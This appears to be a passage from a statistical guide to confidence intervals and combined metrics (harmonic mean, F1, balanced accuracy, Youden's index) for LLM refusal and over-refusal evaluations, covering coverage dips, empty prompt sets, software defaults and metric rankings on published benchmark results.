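When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), so the solution to (1 − p)^n = 0.05 is about −ln(0.05)/n, or 2.996/n. The approximation fails for very small sets. With two trials, it gives an impossible bound of 150%, while the exact solution is 77.6%.

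For 200 prompts without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%, compared with 1.88% from the Wilson interval. The limits differ mainly because the rule of three is a one-sided bound with a 5% chance of error in one direction, whereas a two-sided 95% interval has a nominal 2.5% chance in each. Brown and colleagues use the two-sided counterpart of the rule, with 0.025 on the right side of the equation, to adjust another kind of interval when there are no events. This counterpart gives about 3.69/n, or 1.83% for 200 prompts, which is very close to the Wilson limit.

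The one-sided bound is appropriate if the evaluator decided before the test to claim only that the failure rate is below some level. It is not appropriate to use the Wilson interval in general and switch to 3/n whenever there are no failures. If the true failure rate is just above 1.5% and the set has 200 prompts, this combined procedure misses the true rate when there are no failures (probability 4.9%) or seven or more (probability 3.2%), so its coverage is about 92%.

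The Wilson limit also has a one-sided version, which uses z = 1.645 in place of 1.96. For 200 prompts without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 1.33%. This is a little too low, because a model with a true failure rate just above 1.33% would pass all 200 prompts 6.8% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rule of three is therefore safer for a one-sided claim after a perfect score.

### Where coverage is lowest

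With three runs, the Wilson interval's coverage can fall to 83% when the true rate is near 0% or 100%, although *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* describes it as near nominal. When the true rate is low, coverage depends on which counts have intervals that extend low enough to include that rate.

With 200 prompts, the interval for no failures runs from 0% to 1.88%, and the interval for one failure starts at 0.088%. If the true failure rate is just below 0.088%, only the interval for no failures contains it, so coverage is the probability of observing no failures, which is 83.8%. If the true rate is just above 0.088%, the interval for one failure contains it too, and coverage jumps to 98.6%.

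A larger set doesn't remove the dip. When n is large, the count form of the Wilson formula puts the lower limit for one failure at

[1 + z²/2 − z · √(1 + z²/4)] / n

which is 0.1765/n at the 95% level. The expected number of failures at that rate is 0.1765 however large n becomes, so the probability of having none approaches e^(−0.1765), or 83.8%. Brown and colleagues report this figure as the limiting coverage. The dip only moves closer to zero: its lowest point is at a true rate of 0.18% with 100 prompts and 0.09% with 200. A nominal 99% interval has the same problem, with limiting coverage of 88.9% at 0.1174/n.

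With three runs, the lower limit for one event is 6.1%. If the true rate is just below that, only the interval for no events contains it. Coverage is therefore the probability of no events, which is 0.9385³, or 82.7%, about 12 points below the nominal level. By symmetry, coverage is equally low for an agent with a true success rate just above 93.9%.

There are smaller dips just below the lower limits for two and three failures. With 200 prompts, coverage falls to 89.5% at a failure rate of 0.275% and to 91.6% at 0.511%. A true refusal rate of 99.5% is close to the bottom of the second dip, so the Wilson interval's coverage at that rate is only 92.0%. Brown and colleagues found that the lowest coverage in very large samples is 92% if the expected number of the rarer outcome is at least 1. The deeper dips occur only when the expected number of failures is below 1.

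In all these dips, the interval misses the true rate because the model failed more often than expected, which makes the lower limit on the failure rate too high. Suppose a model fails on one harmful prompt in 1,150, or 0.087%. About 16% of tests with 200 prompts would include at least one failure, and the resulting interval would lie entirely above the true rate.

A safety claim usually depends on the upper limit, which is more reliable than the lower one. A model with a true failure rate just above 1.88% would pass all 200 prompts only 2.2% of the time, close to the intended 2.5%. The dips in coverage therefore have little effect on a claim that the failure rate is below 2%. They matter more when someone uses a single failure to argue that a model has missed a target such as one failure in 1,150 prompts.

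The upper limit is less reliable for very small sets. With three runs and no events, the limit is 56.1%, but an event with a true rate just above 56.1% would occur in none of the three runs 8.4% of the time.

### Average and worst-case coverage

The claim about three runs is easier to defend if it refers to average coverage, which is 95.6% when all true rates from 0 to 1 are weighted equally. A method can do well on average and still do badly at particular rates, so a claim of "near nominal" coverage should make clear whether it refers to the average or to individual rates.

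For models that nearly always refuse, an average over a narrower range is more useful. With 200 prompts, the Wilson interval's average coverage is about 95% for true refusal rates between 99% and 100%, because coverage above 95% at some rates offsets coverage below 95% at others. Between 99.9% and 100%, the average falls to about 92%. The interval performs worst in this range, which is the one that matters to an evaluator who expects a failure rate below 0.1%.

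Statisticians disagree about how much worst-case coverage should matter. In a comment on Brown and colleagues' paper, George Casella objected to an interval that doesn't maintain its stated level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". In another comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that coverage above the nominal level is better than coverage below it, and that the extra width can be small.

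Brown and colleagues replied that a 95% interval should cover the true value approximately 95% of the time, as in most other statistical work. Most models are only approximately true, so a guarantee that requires the model to hold exactly is worth less than it seems. They conceded that the binomial model sometimes holds very precisely.

Prompt sets rarely meet the assumptions of ideal binomial sampling, because evaluators select prompts by hand or from existing collections, and judges make mistakes. A method that guarantees 95% coverage under those assumptions therefore doesn't guarantee it in practice, so average coverage is a reasonable standard for most published refusal rates. A guarantee is easier to justify when a single test decides whether a developer may release a model, because errors in other tests can't balance out a mistake in that one.

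### The modified Wilson limits

Brown and colleagues also propose a way to remove the deepest dips. They keep the Wilson interval for most counts, but use a different lower limit when the count is 1, 2 or, for larger samples, 3. The new limit for a count of x is λ/n, where λ is the solution of

e^(−λ) · [1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(x−1)/(x−1)!] = 0.95

The left side is the probability of fewer than x events under a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The Poisson distribution approximates the binomial much better than the normal distribution does when events are rare. At a true rate just below the new limit, only counts below x have intervals that contain the rate, and the limit is chosen so that those counts have a total probability of 95%.

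The interval for a count of zero extends far above these rates, so only counts that are too high can cause an error. The equation can therefore allow the full 5% for those counts. For one, two and three events, λ is 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818, respectively. The table shows the effect with 200 prompts.

| Failures | Wilson lower limit | Coverage just below that limit | Modified lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
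| 1 | 0.088% | 83.8% | 0.026% |
| 2 | 0.275% | 89.5% | 0.178% |
| 3 | 0.511% | 91.6% | 0.409% |

The same change applies to the upper limit when the count is close to n. For 199 refusals in 200 prompts, the upper limit on the refusal rate moves from 99.91% to 99.97%, and the lower limit stays at 97.2%. The interval for a perfect score doesn't change, because the dip in coverage near 100% comes from the interval for one failure, whose upper limit on the refusal rate is too low.

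The modification's drawbacks are that it makes coverage somewhat higher than 95% at rates very close to 0% or 100% and adds a special case to a simple formula. Agresti and Coull implied in their comment that other corrections near the boundary might work as well, and Brown and colleagues said they felt "somewhat ambivalent" about their own.

The modification moves the upper limit in this example by only 0.06 points, so an evaluator who reports refusal rates to one decimal place has little reason to use it. It is more useful for claims about the lowest failure rate the data allow, such as whether one failure in 200 prompts rules out a rate of one in 2,000 (0.05%). The ordinary Wilson interval excludes that rate, but the modified interval includes it.

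### Sets with no prompts

Sometimes a category has no scored prompts, so k and n are both zero. The observed rate k/n is then undefined. The Wilson interval still has a sensible value, which is easiest to see by writing the score inequality in terms of counts:

(k − np)² ≤ z²np(1 − p)

This inequality is equivalent to the one for rates when n is positive. With k = 0 and n = 0, it becomes 0 ≤ 0, which is true for every p from 0 to 1. The interval therefore runs from 0% to 100%, which means that an evaluator with no data can't exclude any rate.

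The count form of the Wilson limits leads to the same result, although it contains the term k(n − k)/n, which is also undefined at n = 0. When k is zero, this term is zero for every positive n, so it stays at zero as n shrinks. The limits then approach

(z²/2 ± z²/2)/z²

or 0 and 1. The short formulas for perfect scores agree: at n = 0, z²/(n + z²) is 1 and n/(n + z²) is 0. The upper limit for no events is 65.8% with two prompts and 79.3% with one, so 100% with none continues the pattern.

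The midpoint of this interval, 50%, is not an estimate of the rate. In a results table, the correct entry for the rate is a blank or "no data", with n = 0 and, if there is an interval column, 0% to 100%.

### How a cell becomes empty

The simplest cause of an empty cell is that nobody wrote or selected prompts for that category. A cell can also be empty when an evaluator divides prompts by the model's behaviour. For example, RISA's accuracy on mistaken refusals can be measured only on safe prompts that the model refused at first, so a model that makes fewer of these mistakes leaves fewer test cases. If Llama-3.2-3B refuses 2% of safe prompts, it would refuse none in a fresh set of 100 about 13% of the time, and the cell would be empty.

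Failed calls and missing labels also reduce n. In *SomaliBench Eval*, four calls failed for technical reasons and succeeded on a retry. The judge, a Claude model, declined to classify another 34 of the 800 responses because of its safety training, and the benchmark's author labeled those by hand. Dropping them would have removed 22 Somali responses, 17 of which were unclear, so the missing labels were not a random sample.

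Evaluators also differ in how they treat responses that are cut off at the length limit. *LatentMD* excludes them from n. Lee and colleagues kept the 8 truncated responses among the 30 they collected from OpenAI's API. If a model is wordy and the limit is low, excluding truncated responses can leave a cell with no responses.

Unclear responses can have an even larger effect. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the multilingual model Aya-23-8B refused 5 of 100 harmful Somali prompts, complied with 4 and gave 91 responses that the evaluators could not classify. Its refusal rate is 5% if the unclear responses stay in n. Dropping them reduces n to 9 and raises the refusal rate to 55.6%, with a Wilson interval from 26.7% to 81.1%. This interval reflects the smaller n, but it describes a different quantity, the refusal rate among responses clear enough to classify. If all 100 responses had been unclear, the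 second rate would be undefined, and the first would be 0% with an upper limit of 3.7%.

### What software returns

Common statistics packages have different default methods, so they can return different intervals for the same perfect score. For 0 failures in 200 prompts, the Wilson upper limit is 1.88%. The `proportion_confint` function in statsmodels, a Python library, defaults to the Wald interval, which runs from 0% to 0%. SciPy's `proportion_ci` defaults to an interval based on exact binomial probabilities, with an upper limit of 1.83%. R's `prop.test` defaults to a Wilson interval with a continuity correction, which allows for counts being whole numbers and raises the upper limit to 2.35%. To get the plain Wilson interval, the user has to set the method to "wilson" in both Python functions, or set `correct = FALSE` in R.

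When n = 0, a package function that starts by computing k/n divides 0 by 0. This raises an error in plain Python and produces NaN ("not a number") in R and in Python's NumPy library. The function may stop or pass the NaN on to later calculations, and its behaviour can change between versions. It is safer to check for n = 0 before calling the function and return 0 and 1 as the limits, with no value for the rate.

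Some programmers avoid the division error by setting the rate to 0 when n is 0. This turns missing data into a result whose meaning depends on which outcome the code counts. On harmful prompts, a refusal rate of 0% is the worst possible score, while a compliance rate of 0% is the best. If the code sets both rates to 0, they add up to 0% instead of 100%.

The false zero also distorts any summary that uses it. If a model refuses 94% of the prompts in each of six categories and a seventh category has no prompts, counting the seventh as 0% lowers the average across categories to 80.6%. A harmonic mean that includes a false zero is itself zero.

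An interval from 0% to 0% is worse, because it implies certainty when there is no data. Suppose a developer will release a model only if the upper limit on its failure rate is below 1%. If every call in the test fails and the software returns 0% to 0%, the model passes without answering any prompts. With the correct interval of 0% to 100%, it doesn't pass.

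## Wilson compared with exact, Bayesian and bootstrap intervals

The Wilson interval approximates the binomial distribution with a normal one. Exact intervals use the binomial probabilities directly, Bayesian intervals combine the count with a prior distribution, and bootstrap intervals come from resampling the data thousands of times. For 188 refusals in 200 prompts, all four intervals are nearly the same. They differ more when the prompt set is small or the rate is close to 0% or 100%.

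### How the rivals work

C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published their "exact" interval in 1934. Like the Wilson interval, it contains every true rate that a test would not reject, but the test adds up exact binomial probabilities. The limits of the 95% interval for a count of k solve two equations:

P(K ≥ k) = 0.025 at the lower limit

P(K ≤ k) = 0.025 at the upper limit

The lower limit is 0 if k is 0, and the upper limit is 1 if k is n. Software usually computes the limits as quantiles of the beta distribution, which solve the same equations. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

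The Clopper–Pearson interval is the only one in this comparison with guaranteed coverage of at least 95% at every true rate. Suppose the true refusal rate is 94% and the set has 200 prompts. The interval excludes the true rate only if the model refuses at least 195 prompts or at most 180. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 1.8%, so coverage is 96.4%. Coverage is usually above 95% because the probability in each tail can't exceed 2.5% and, since counts are whole numbers, is rarely exactly 2.5%.

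Agresti and Coull proposed a simpler approximation for the 95% level: add two refusals and two non-refusals to the data, then apply the Wald formula. Brown and colleagues generalised it to any confidence level by adding z²/2 of each outcome. With p̃ = (k + z²/2)/(n + z²), the Agresti–Coull interval is

p̃ ± z · √(p̃(1 − p̃)/(n + z²))

It has the same midpoint as the Wilson interval and is never narrower.

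A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution for the true rate. If the prior is Beta(a, a), the distribution after the test, called the posterior, is Beta(k + a, n − k + a). With a = 1, the prior is uniform and treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. The Jeffreys prior uses a = ½, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. The usual 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile of the posterior to the 97.5% quantile.

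The posterior also gives the probability that a particular claim is true. With a uniform prior and 188 refusals in 200 prompts, the probability that the true refusal rate is above 90% is about 97%. That figure depends on the prior, under which a refusal rate below 50% is as likely as one above it.

The Jeffreys interval also has a non-Bayesian justification. Brown and colleagues show that its limits are close to those of the mid-P interval, a version of the Clopper–Pearson interval that includes only half the probability of the observed count in each tail. The mid-P interval is therefore narrower than the ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval, but its coverage is not guaranteed to reach the nominal level.

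The percentile bootstrap draws 200 labels at random, with replacement, from the 200 observed ones and computes the refusal rate. It repeats this thousands of times and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these rates as the limits. For a single refusal rate, the resampling is unnecessary because the number of refusals in each resample follows a binomial distribution with the observed rate as its probability. The bootstrap therefore shares the Wald interval's basic fault of measuring chance variation only at the observed rate. If the model refuses every prompt, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width.

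The table shows the intervals that all of these methods give for the running example and for a test in which a model answers none of 100 harmful prompts. The bootstrap limits are those that a very large number of resamples would give.

| Method | Refusal rate, 188 of 200 | Failure rate, 0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 89.8% to 96.5% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 89.8% to 96.9% | 0% to 3.6% |
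| Agresti–Coull | 89.7% to 96.6% | −0.7% to 4.4% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 90.1% to 96.7% | 0% to 2.5% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 89.8% to 96.5% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 90.5% to 97.0% | 0% to 0% |

In the running example, the methods' limits differ by less than a percentage point. When the count is zero, the Agresti–Coull interval has a negative lower limit, which an evaluator would cut to 0%. The uniform-prior interval still excludes a failure rate of exactly zero, because it always removes 2.5% of the posterior from each end.

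The Jeffreys upper limit of 2.5% has a more serious problem, because a model with a true failure rate just above it would pass all 100 prompts about 8% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. Brown and colleagues noticed this and replaced the Jeffreys limit for a zero count with the Clopper–Pearson limit, which is 3.6% in this case. An evaluator who uses Jeffreys intervals for refusal rates should do the same.

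### How their coverage compares

Agresti and Coull calculated the coverage of nominal 95% intervals at every true rate from 0 to 1. The table shows the average coverage of the Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals, and the share of true rates at which each interval's coverage is between 93% and 97%.

| Prompts (n) | Clopper–Pearson, average | Wilson, average | Clopper–Pearson, share from 93% to 97% | Wilson, share from 93% to 97% |
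|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.0% | 95.5% | 0.0% | 46.3% |
| 30 | 97.3% | 95.2% | 39.5% | 88.2% |
| 100 | 96.5% | 95.1% | 83.0% | 96.8% |

With 100 prompts, for 96% of true rates, the Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% than the Clopper–Pearson interval's. Agresti and Coull found similar results when they repeated the calculation with true rates concentrated around 10%, which by symmetry also represents refusal rates around 90%.

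Many current models have refusal rates above 90%. The next table gives exact coverage for 200 prompts at some of these higher rates, with 50% for comparison.

| True refusal rate | Wilson | Agresti–Coull | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| 94.0% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 96.4% |
| 99.0% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 99.5% | 92.0% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

The uniform-prior interval has almost the same coverage as the Wilson interval at all four rates. When the true rate is 99.5%, the Wilson interval misses it about four times as often as the Clopper–Pearson interval does. All the extra misses occur when the model fails on exactly three prompts.

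Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated language model evaluations. They drew 100 true rates from a uniform distribution and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of the 80,000 datasets, they computed intervals by several methods at 100 nominal confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%, using 10,000 resamples for the bootstrap.

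With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem, which are Wald intervals for a single rate, had 92.5% coverage. This is close to Agresti and Coull's exact average of 92.2%. Bootstrap coverage was also too low. Both methods produced wider intervals than necessary for any given level of actual coverage. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals had close to nominal coverage even in small samples, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one.

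The study's design guaranteed the Bayesian interval's good result. If the true rates come from the same distribution as the prior, 95% credible intervals contain the true rate in 95% of datasets on average, whatever the sample size. Bowyer and colleagues used a uniform distribution for both. The Wilson interval had no such guarantee, so its result is better evidence of how the method performs in general.

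They also tried other distributions for the true rates while keeping the uniform prior in the analysis. One put most rates between about 76% and 90%, another was its mirror image, and a third was centred on 50%. With these distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, but this improved fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. Their coverage was generally at least as good as that of intervals based on the central limit theorem. Further tests with fixed true rates of 50%, 80% and 95% gave similar results. None of these tests focused on rates of 98% or 99%, where exact calculations like those in the table are more informative.

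André and colleagues based their true rates on real models instead of assuming them. They took the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical image classification tasks, fitted a smooth distribution to each set of outputs, and treated it as the truth. They then drew 10,000 synthetic samples at each of several sizes from each distribution. The Wilson formula applies to only one of the study's metrics, accuracy.

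With 10 images, the Wilson interval's median coverage was close to 95%, compared with 91% for the percentile bootstrap and 88% for BCa, a bootstrap that corrects for bias and skewness. The higher coverage did not come from wider intervals. Clopper–Pearson coverage was consistently too high, and the Wald interval performed poorly. The difference between the Wilson and bootstrap intervals was statistically significant at every sample size, but André and colleagues considered it meaningful only below 25 images.

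That threshold should not be applied to refusal rates. It is based on median coverage over 228 combinations of model and task, so coverage could still be poor for the most accurate models. With 200 prompts and a true refusal rate of 99.5%, 37% of samples contain no failures. The bootstrap interval misses the true rate in all of those samples, so its coverage is at most 63%.

For samples of up to 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson and Jeffreys intervals equally. With about 20 or fewer observations, the Agresti–Coull interval is wider than the Jeffreys interval by 2 to 4 percentage points or more on average. They prefer Agresti–Coull in larger samples because it is simpler, but in their reply to comments they favor the Wilson interval if the need for simplicity can be relaxed "even a little". In their own comment, Agresti and Coull prefer the Wilson interval for statistical practice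 and the Agresti–Coull interval for elementary teaching. An evaluator whose software includes the Wilson interval therefore has little reason to use Agresti–Coull.

### The price of guaranteed coverage

The Clopper–Pearson interval is called "exact" because it is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, not because its coverage exactly matches the nominal level. Brown and colleagues call the interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the nominal level. Even then, they point to better exact methods.

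One of these is the Blyth–Still–Casella interval. For each candidate rate, the method uses a small range of counts with a total probability of at least 95%, without requiring each tail to stay below 2.5%. In their comment, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta found that for n = 25, this interval was narrower on average than the Wilson interval when the true rate was below 10% or above 90%, and wider in between. Brown and colleagues replied that the guaranteed intervals in this comparison could be 8% to 10% wider than the Jeffreys or Wilson intervals, which they didn't consider negligible.

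For refusal rates above 90%, the comparison favours Corcoran and Mehta, since the guarantee adds no width on average. However, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval limits only the total chance of an error in either direction, so the chance that its lower limit is too high can be more than 2.5%. A claim that rests on that limit alone has a weaker guarantee than it would with the Clopper–Pearson interval.

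George Casella suggested another option, the continuity correction that R's `prop.test` applies to the Wilson interval by default. Brown and colleagues objected that the corrected interval is extremely conservative yet doesn't guarantee 95% coverage at every true rate. R users who want that guarantee can get the Clopper–Pearson interval from `binom.test`.

In the running example, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 7.1 percentage points wide and the Wilson interval 6.7. An evaluator using Clopper–Pearson would need a little over 20 extra prompts to get an interval as narrow as Wilson's. Nearly all of the extra width is at the upper limit, which is 96.9% for Clopper–Pearson and 96.5% for Wilson. The lower limits are almost identical, at 89.75% and 89.81%, so using Clopper–Pearson for its coverage guarantee barely weakens a safety claim that depends on the lower limit of the refusal rate.

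To show with a two-sided 95% interval that the failure rate is below 1%, an evaluator needs 368 prompts without a failure using Clopper–Pearson and 381 using Wilson, so Clopper–Pearson's guarantee of at least 95% coverage requires no extra prompts here.

### Claims about one limit

The claim that a model refuses more than 90% of harmful prompts is one-sided. With 188 refusals, the lower limits of the two-sided Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are both just below 90%, so neither interval supports the claim. The one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson lower bound, found by solving P(K ≥ 188) = 0.05 for the refusal rate, is 90.5%, which does support it.

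If the true refusal rate is 90%, the chance of 188 or more refusals is 3.2%. The conclusions differ because this is below the 5% that the one-sided bound allows but above the 2.5% allowed on each side of a two-sided interval. The evaluator therefore has to choose one or the other before the test.

The Wilson interval is less suitable for one-sided claims. Brown and colleagues explain that its errors in the two directions partly cancel, so its two-sided coverage can be good even when neither limit is as accurate on its own. For 188 refusals, the one-sided Wilson bound is 90.6%. A model with a true rate just below that would refuse 188 or more prompts about 5.7% of the time, rather than the nominal 5%, so the bound is slightly too high.

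The problem is larger for perfect scores. To show that a failure rate is below 1% with a one-sided 95% bound, an evaluator needs 299 prompts without a failure using the exact method, but only 268 using the Wilson formula.

Brown and colleagues take no firm position on whether a two-sided interval should also be accurate on each side, but suggest that it may depend on whether people will use its limits separately. Developers often compare a safety threshold with only one limit, so the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound is the better choice when a developer must show that a failure rate is below a stated maximum. This is especially true if the developer also chooses the number of prompts, because an approximate method may make the test too easy to pass at some set sizes.

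Guaranteed coverage can also matter when someone argues that a model has missed a target. After one failure in 200 prompts, the ordinary Wilson interval rules out a failure rate of one in 2,000 (0.05%), but the Clopper–Pearson interval doesn't, because its lower limit is 0.013%. The exact method is safer here because the Wilson interval's coverage can dip below the nominal level.

Neither method accounts for errors outside the binomial model. If the judge mislabels one harmful answer in a set of 200 as a refusal, the observed refusal rate rises by 0.5 percentage points. That is about nine times the difference between the two-sided Wilson and Clopper–Pearson lower limits in the running example.

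### When the choice matters

For a descriptive table of rates from a few hundred prompts, the choice between the Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals rarely changes a conclusion. The compliance rate in the running example, 225 of 250, has a Wilson interval from 85.7% to 93.1% and a Clopper–Pearson interval from 85.6% to 93.4%. The rule for classifying partial refusals can matter far more. It changed Llama 2's compliance rate on XSTest by more than 20 points.

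The methods diverge when an evaluator divides a prompt set into small categories. If a model answers none of the 10 harmful prompts in a category, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0% with the bootstrap, 21.7% with the unmodified Jeffreys interval, 27.8% with Wilson, 28.5% with the uniform prior, 30.8% with Clopper–Pearson and 32.1% with Agresti–Coull. A report should name its method in such cases, although none except the bootstrap would support a claim that the failure rate is below 20%.

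## The harmonic mean of refusal and compliance

A Wilson interval describes the uncertainty in one rate, but even a precisely measured refusal rate can't show whether a model recognises harm or refuses everything. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) gives an example from safety tests with encoded prompts. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the encoded harmful prompts, which could equally mean that it recognises harm through the encoding or that it refuses anything encoded. Telling these explanations apart requires encoded benign prompts.

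Some papers report both rates. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), for example, reports that a model trained to give a fixed refusal declined 76.0% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones. Two models can't be ranked this way if each is better on a different rate, so other evaluators combine the two rates into a single score, often their harmonic mean.

### Definition and limiting values

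With R for the refusal rate on harmful prompts and C for the compliance rate on benign ones, the harmonic mean is

H = 2RC/(R + C)

An equivalent form averages the reciprocals of the rates:

1/H = (1/R + 1/C)/2

In the running example, R is 0.94 and C is 0.90, so H is 1.692/1.84, or 0.920. The arithmetic mean is also 0.920. The two means differ by

(R + C)/2 − H = (R − C)²/[2(R + C)]

which is only 0.0004 here. The gap grows with the square of the difference between the rates. If a model refuses every harmful prompt but answers only 10% of benign ones, the arithmetic mean is 0.55 and H is 0.18. If it answers no benign prompts at all, the arithmetic mean is 0.50 and H is 0.

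H lies between the lower rate and the arithmetic mean, and it never exceeds twice the lower rate. It penalizes imbalance only slightly when both rates are high. If R and C are both at least 90%, H is at most 0.3 percentage points below the arithmetic mean, which is far less than the sampling error on a few hundred prompts. The choice between the two means therefore matters mainly for models with a low score on one of the two rates.

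The formula needs the compliance rate, not the over-refusal rate, because every input to a harmonic mean must be a number for which higher is better. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explicitly converts the over-refusal rate to a compliance rate. Using the running example's over-refusal rate of 0.10 by mistake would give 0.18 instead of 0.92, and the same mistake would give a model that never refused a benign prompt a score of 0.

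When both rates are 0, the formula gives 0/0, so H needs a value by convention. The natural choice is H = 0, the only value that keeps H continuous there, since H can't exceed twice the lower rate and so approaches 0 as R and C do. *RePolicy* (2026), which trains safeguards for AI agents, likewise sets its F1 score to zero when the denominator is zero. H remains undefined for an empty prompt set.

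### F1 depends on the mix of prompts

F1 is also a harmonic mean, but of precision and recall. If a refusal counts as a detection of harm, recall is R, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. Precision is the share of refused prompts that are harmful, so it depends on how many benign prompts are in the set.

In the running example, the model refuses 188 harmful prompts and 25 benign ones. Precision is 188/213, or 88.3%, recall is 94.0%, and F1 is 0.91. Suppose the evaluator adds benign prompts until there are 2,000, and the model still answers 90% of them. It now refuses 200 benign prompts, precision drops to 48.5%, and F1 falls to 0.64. H stays at 0.92 because the model still refuses harmful prompts and answers benign ones at the same rates.

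With b for the number of benign prompts per harmful one, the relationship is

F1 = 2R/[1 + R + b(1 − C)]

A model that refuses everything has an F1 of 2/(2 + b), where b is the ratio of benign to harmful prompts. With 200 harmful and 250 benign prompts, that is 0.62. F1 ignores correctly answered benign prompts, so a model can get a fairly high F1 without answering any of them.

*RePolicy* averages F1 over six benchmarks, giving each the same weight regardless of its size or its share of unsafe examples. A safeguard with identical R and C on two benchmarks would have different F1 scores if the benchmarks had different shares of unsafe examples. F1 is informative when the prompt mix matches the requests a deployed model receives, because precision then estimates the share of the model's refusals that are justified. Few refusal benchmarks try to reproduce that mix.

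Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one with harmful prompts as the class to detect and one with benign prompts. It treats the two classes more evenly but still depends on their sizes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, used it to tune a filter placed around a small Qwen model. They used 720 harmful prompts (520 from AdvBench and 200 from XSTest) and the 250 safe prompts from XSTest. They compared the model alone, the model with a filter that blocks prompts it rates as probably harmful, and the model with a tiered filter that lets the model respond to borderline prompts and then checks the response. The table counts a blocked prompt as a refusal, and all the scores can be calculated from the published counts.

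| Configuration | Harmful prompts refused | Benign prompts answered | Arithmetic mean | H | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 193 of 720 (26.8%) | 247 of 250 (98.8%) | 0.628 | 0.422 | 0.452 |
| Single filter | 703 of 720 (97.6%) | 223 of 250 (89.2%) | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.940 |
| Tiered filter | 680 of 720 (94.4%) | 240 of 250 (96.0%) | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.935 |

Macro-F1 ranks the single filter above the tiered one, but H ranks them the other way round. The tiered filter lets through 23 more harmful prompts than the single filter and 17 more benign ones. The refusal rate on harmful prompts therefore falls by 3.2 percentage points, while the compliance rate on benign prompts rises by 6.8, so H rises. Macro-F1 falls because the harmful prompts outnumber the benign ones almost three to one. If the two sets were the same size and the rates stayed the same, macro-F1 would also be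 higher for the tiered filter, at 0.952 compared with 0.934.

H still depends on which harmful prompts are in the set. The tiered filter let through only 3 of the 520 AdvBench prompts but 37 of the 200 from XSTest. If XSTest is the only source of harmful prompts, H is 0.908 for the single filter and 0.882 for the tiered one, so the order reverses again. Wang and colleagues reduce the influence of set size by averaging the per-dataset rates. In their safety average, a set of 100 prompts counts as much as one of 9,756. Neither pooling the prompts nor averaging over datasets is neutral, so an evaluator needs to report which method produced R and C.

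### Balanced accuracy and Youden's index

Balanced accuracy is the unweighted mean of the recall for each class. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) uses it for agents that can execute an action, ask the user or block the action, which makes three classes. With only harmful and benign prompts, the two recalls are R and C, and balanced accuracy is their arithmetic mean:

BA = (R + C)/2

W. J. Youden proposed a closely related index for diagnostic tests in 1950:

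J = R + C − 1

Youden's index equals 2 × BA − 1, so it ranks models in the same order as balanced accuracy. It is 0 for a model that is equally likely to refuse harmful and benign prompts, and negative for a model that refuses benign prompts more often than harmful ones. Of these measures, only F1 depends on the ratio of harmful to benign prompts, which is 200 to 250 in the table.

| Behaviour | R | C | H | Balanced accuracy | Youden's index | F1 |
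|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 94% | 90% | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Refuses all harmful and 90% of benign prompts | 100% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses half of each set at random | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.47 |

The last row shows a weakness of H. A model that flips a coin for every prompt can't tell harmful requests from benign ones, yet its H is 0.50. A model that refuses 99% of harmful prompts and answers 20% of benign ones can partly tell them apart, but its H is only 0.33. Youden's index, which is 0 for the first model and 0.19 for the second, ranks them more sensibly. H measures whether both rates are high, not whether the model can distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

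*SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) presents a method for merging several language models into one. Its main safety benchmarks contained only harmful prompts, so the paper also tests the merged models on 940 benign prompts and reports a balanced score, the arithmetic mean of refusal on harmful prompts and compliance on benign ones. With Gemma-2-9B, the SLIM model refused 58.6% of harmful prompts and 5.6% of benign ones, for a balanced score of 76.5. A model made by a rival method, based on randomly chosen mixtures, refused 66.6% and 19.3%, for a score of 73.6. The harmonic mean puts the rival slightly ahead, 73.0 to 72.3, because it depends more on the lower of the two rates.

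That reversal is fragile because the rival's rates are averages of three runs, and its over-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 16.4 percentage points across them. Computing H for each run and then averaging can never give a higher result than computing H from the averaged rates, and with this much variation the result could easily fall below 72.3.

### The case for the harmonic mean

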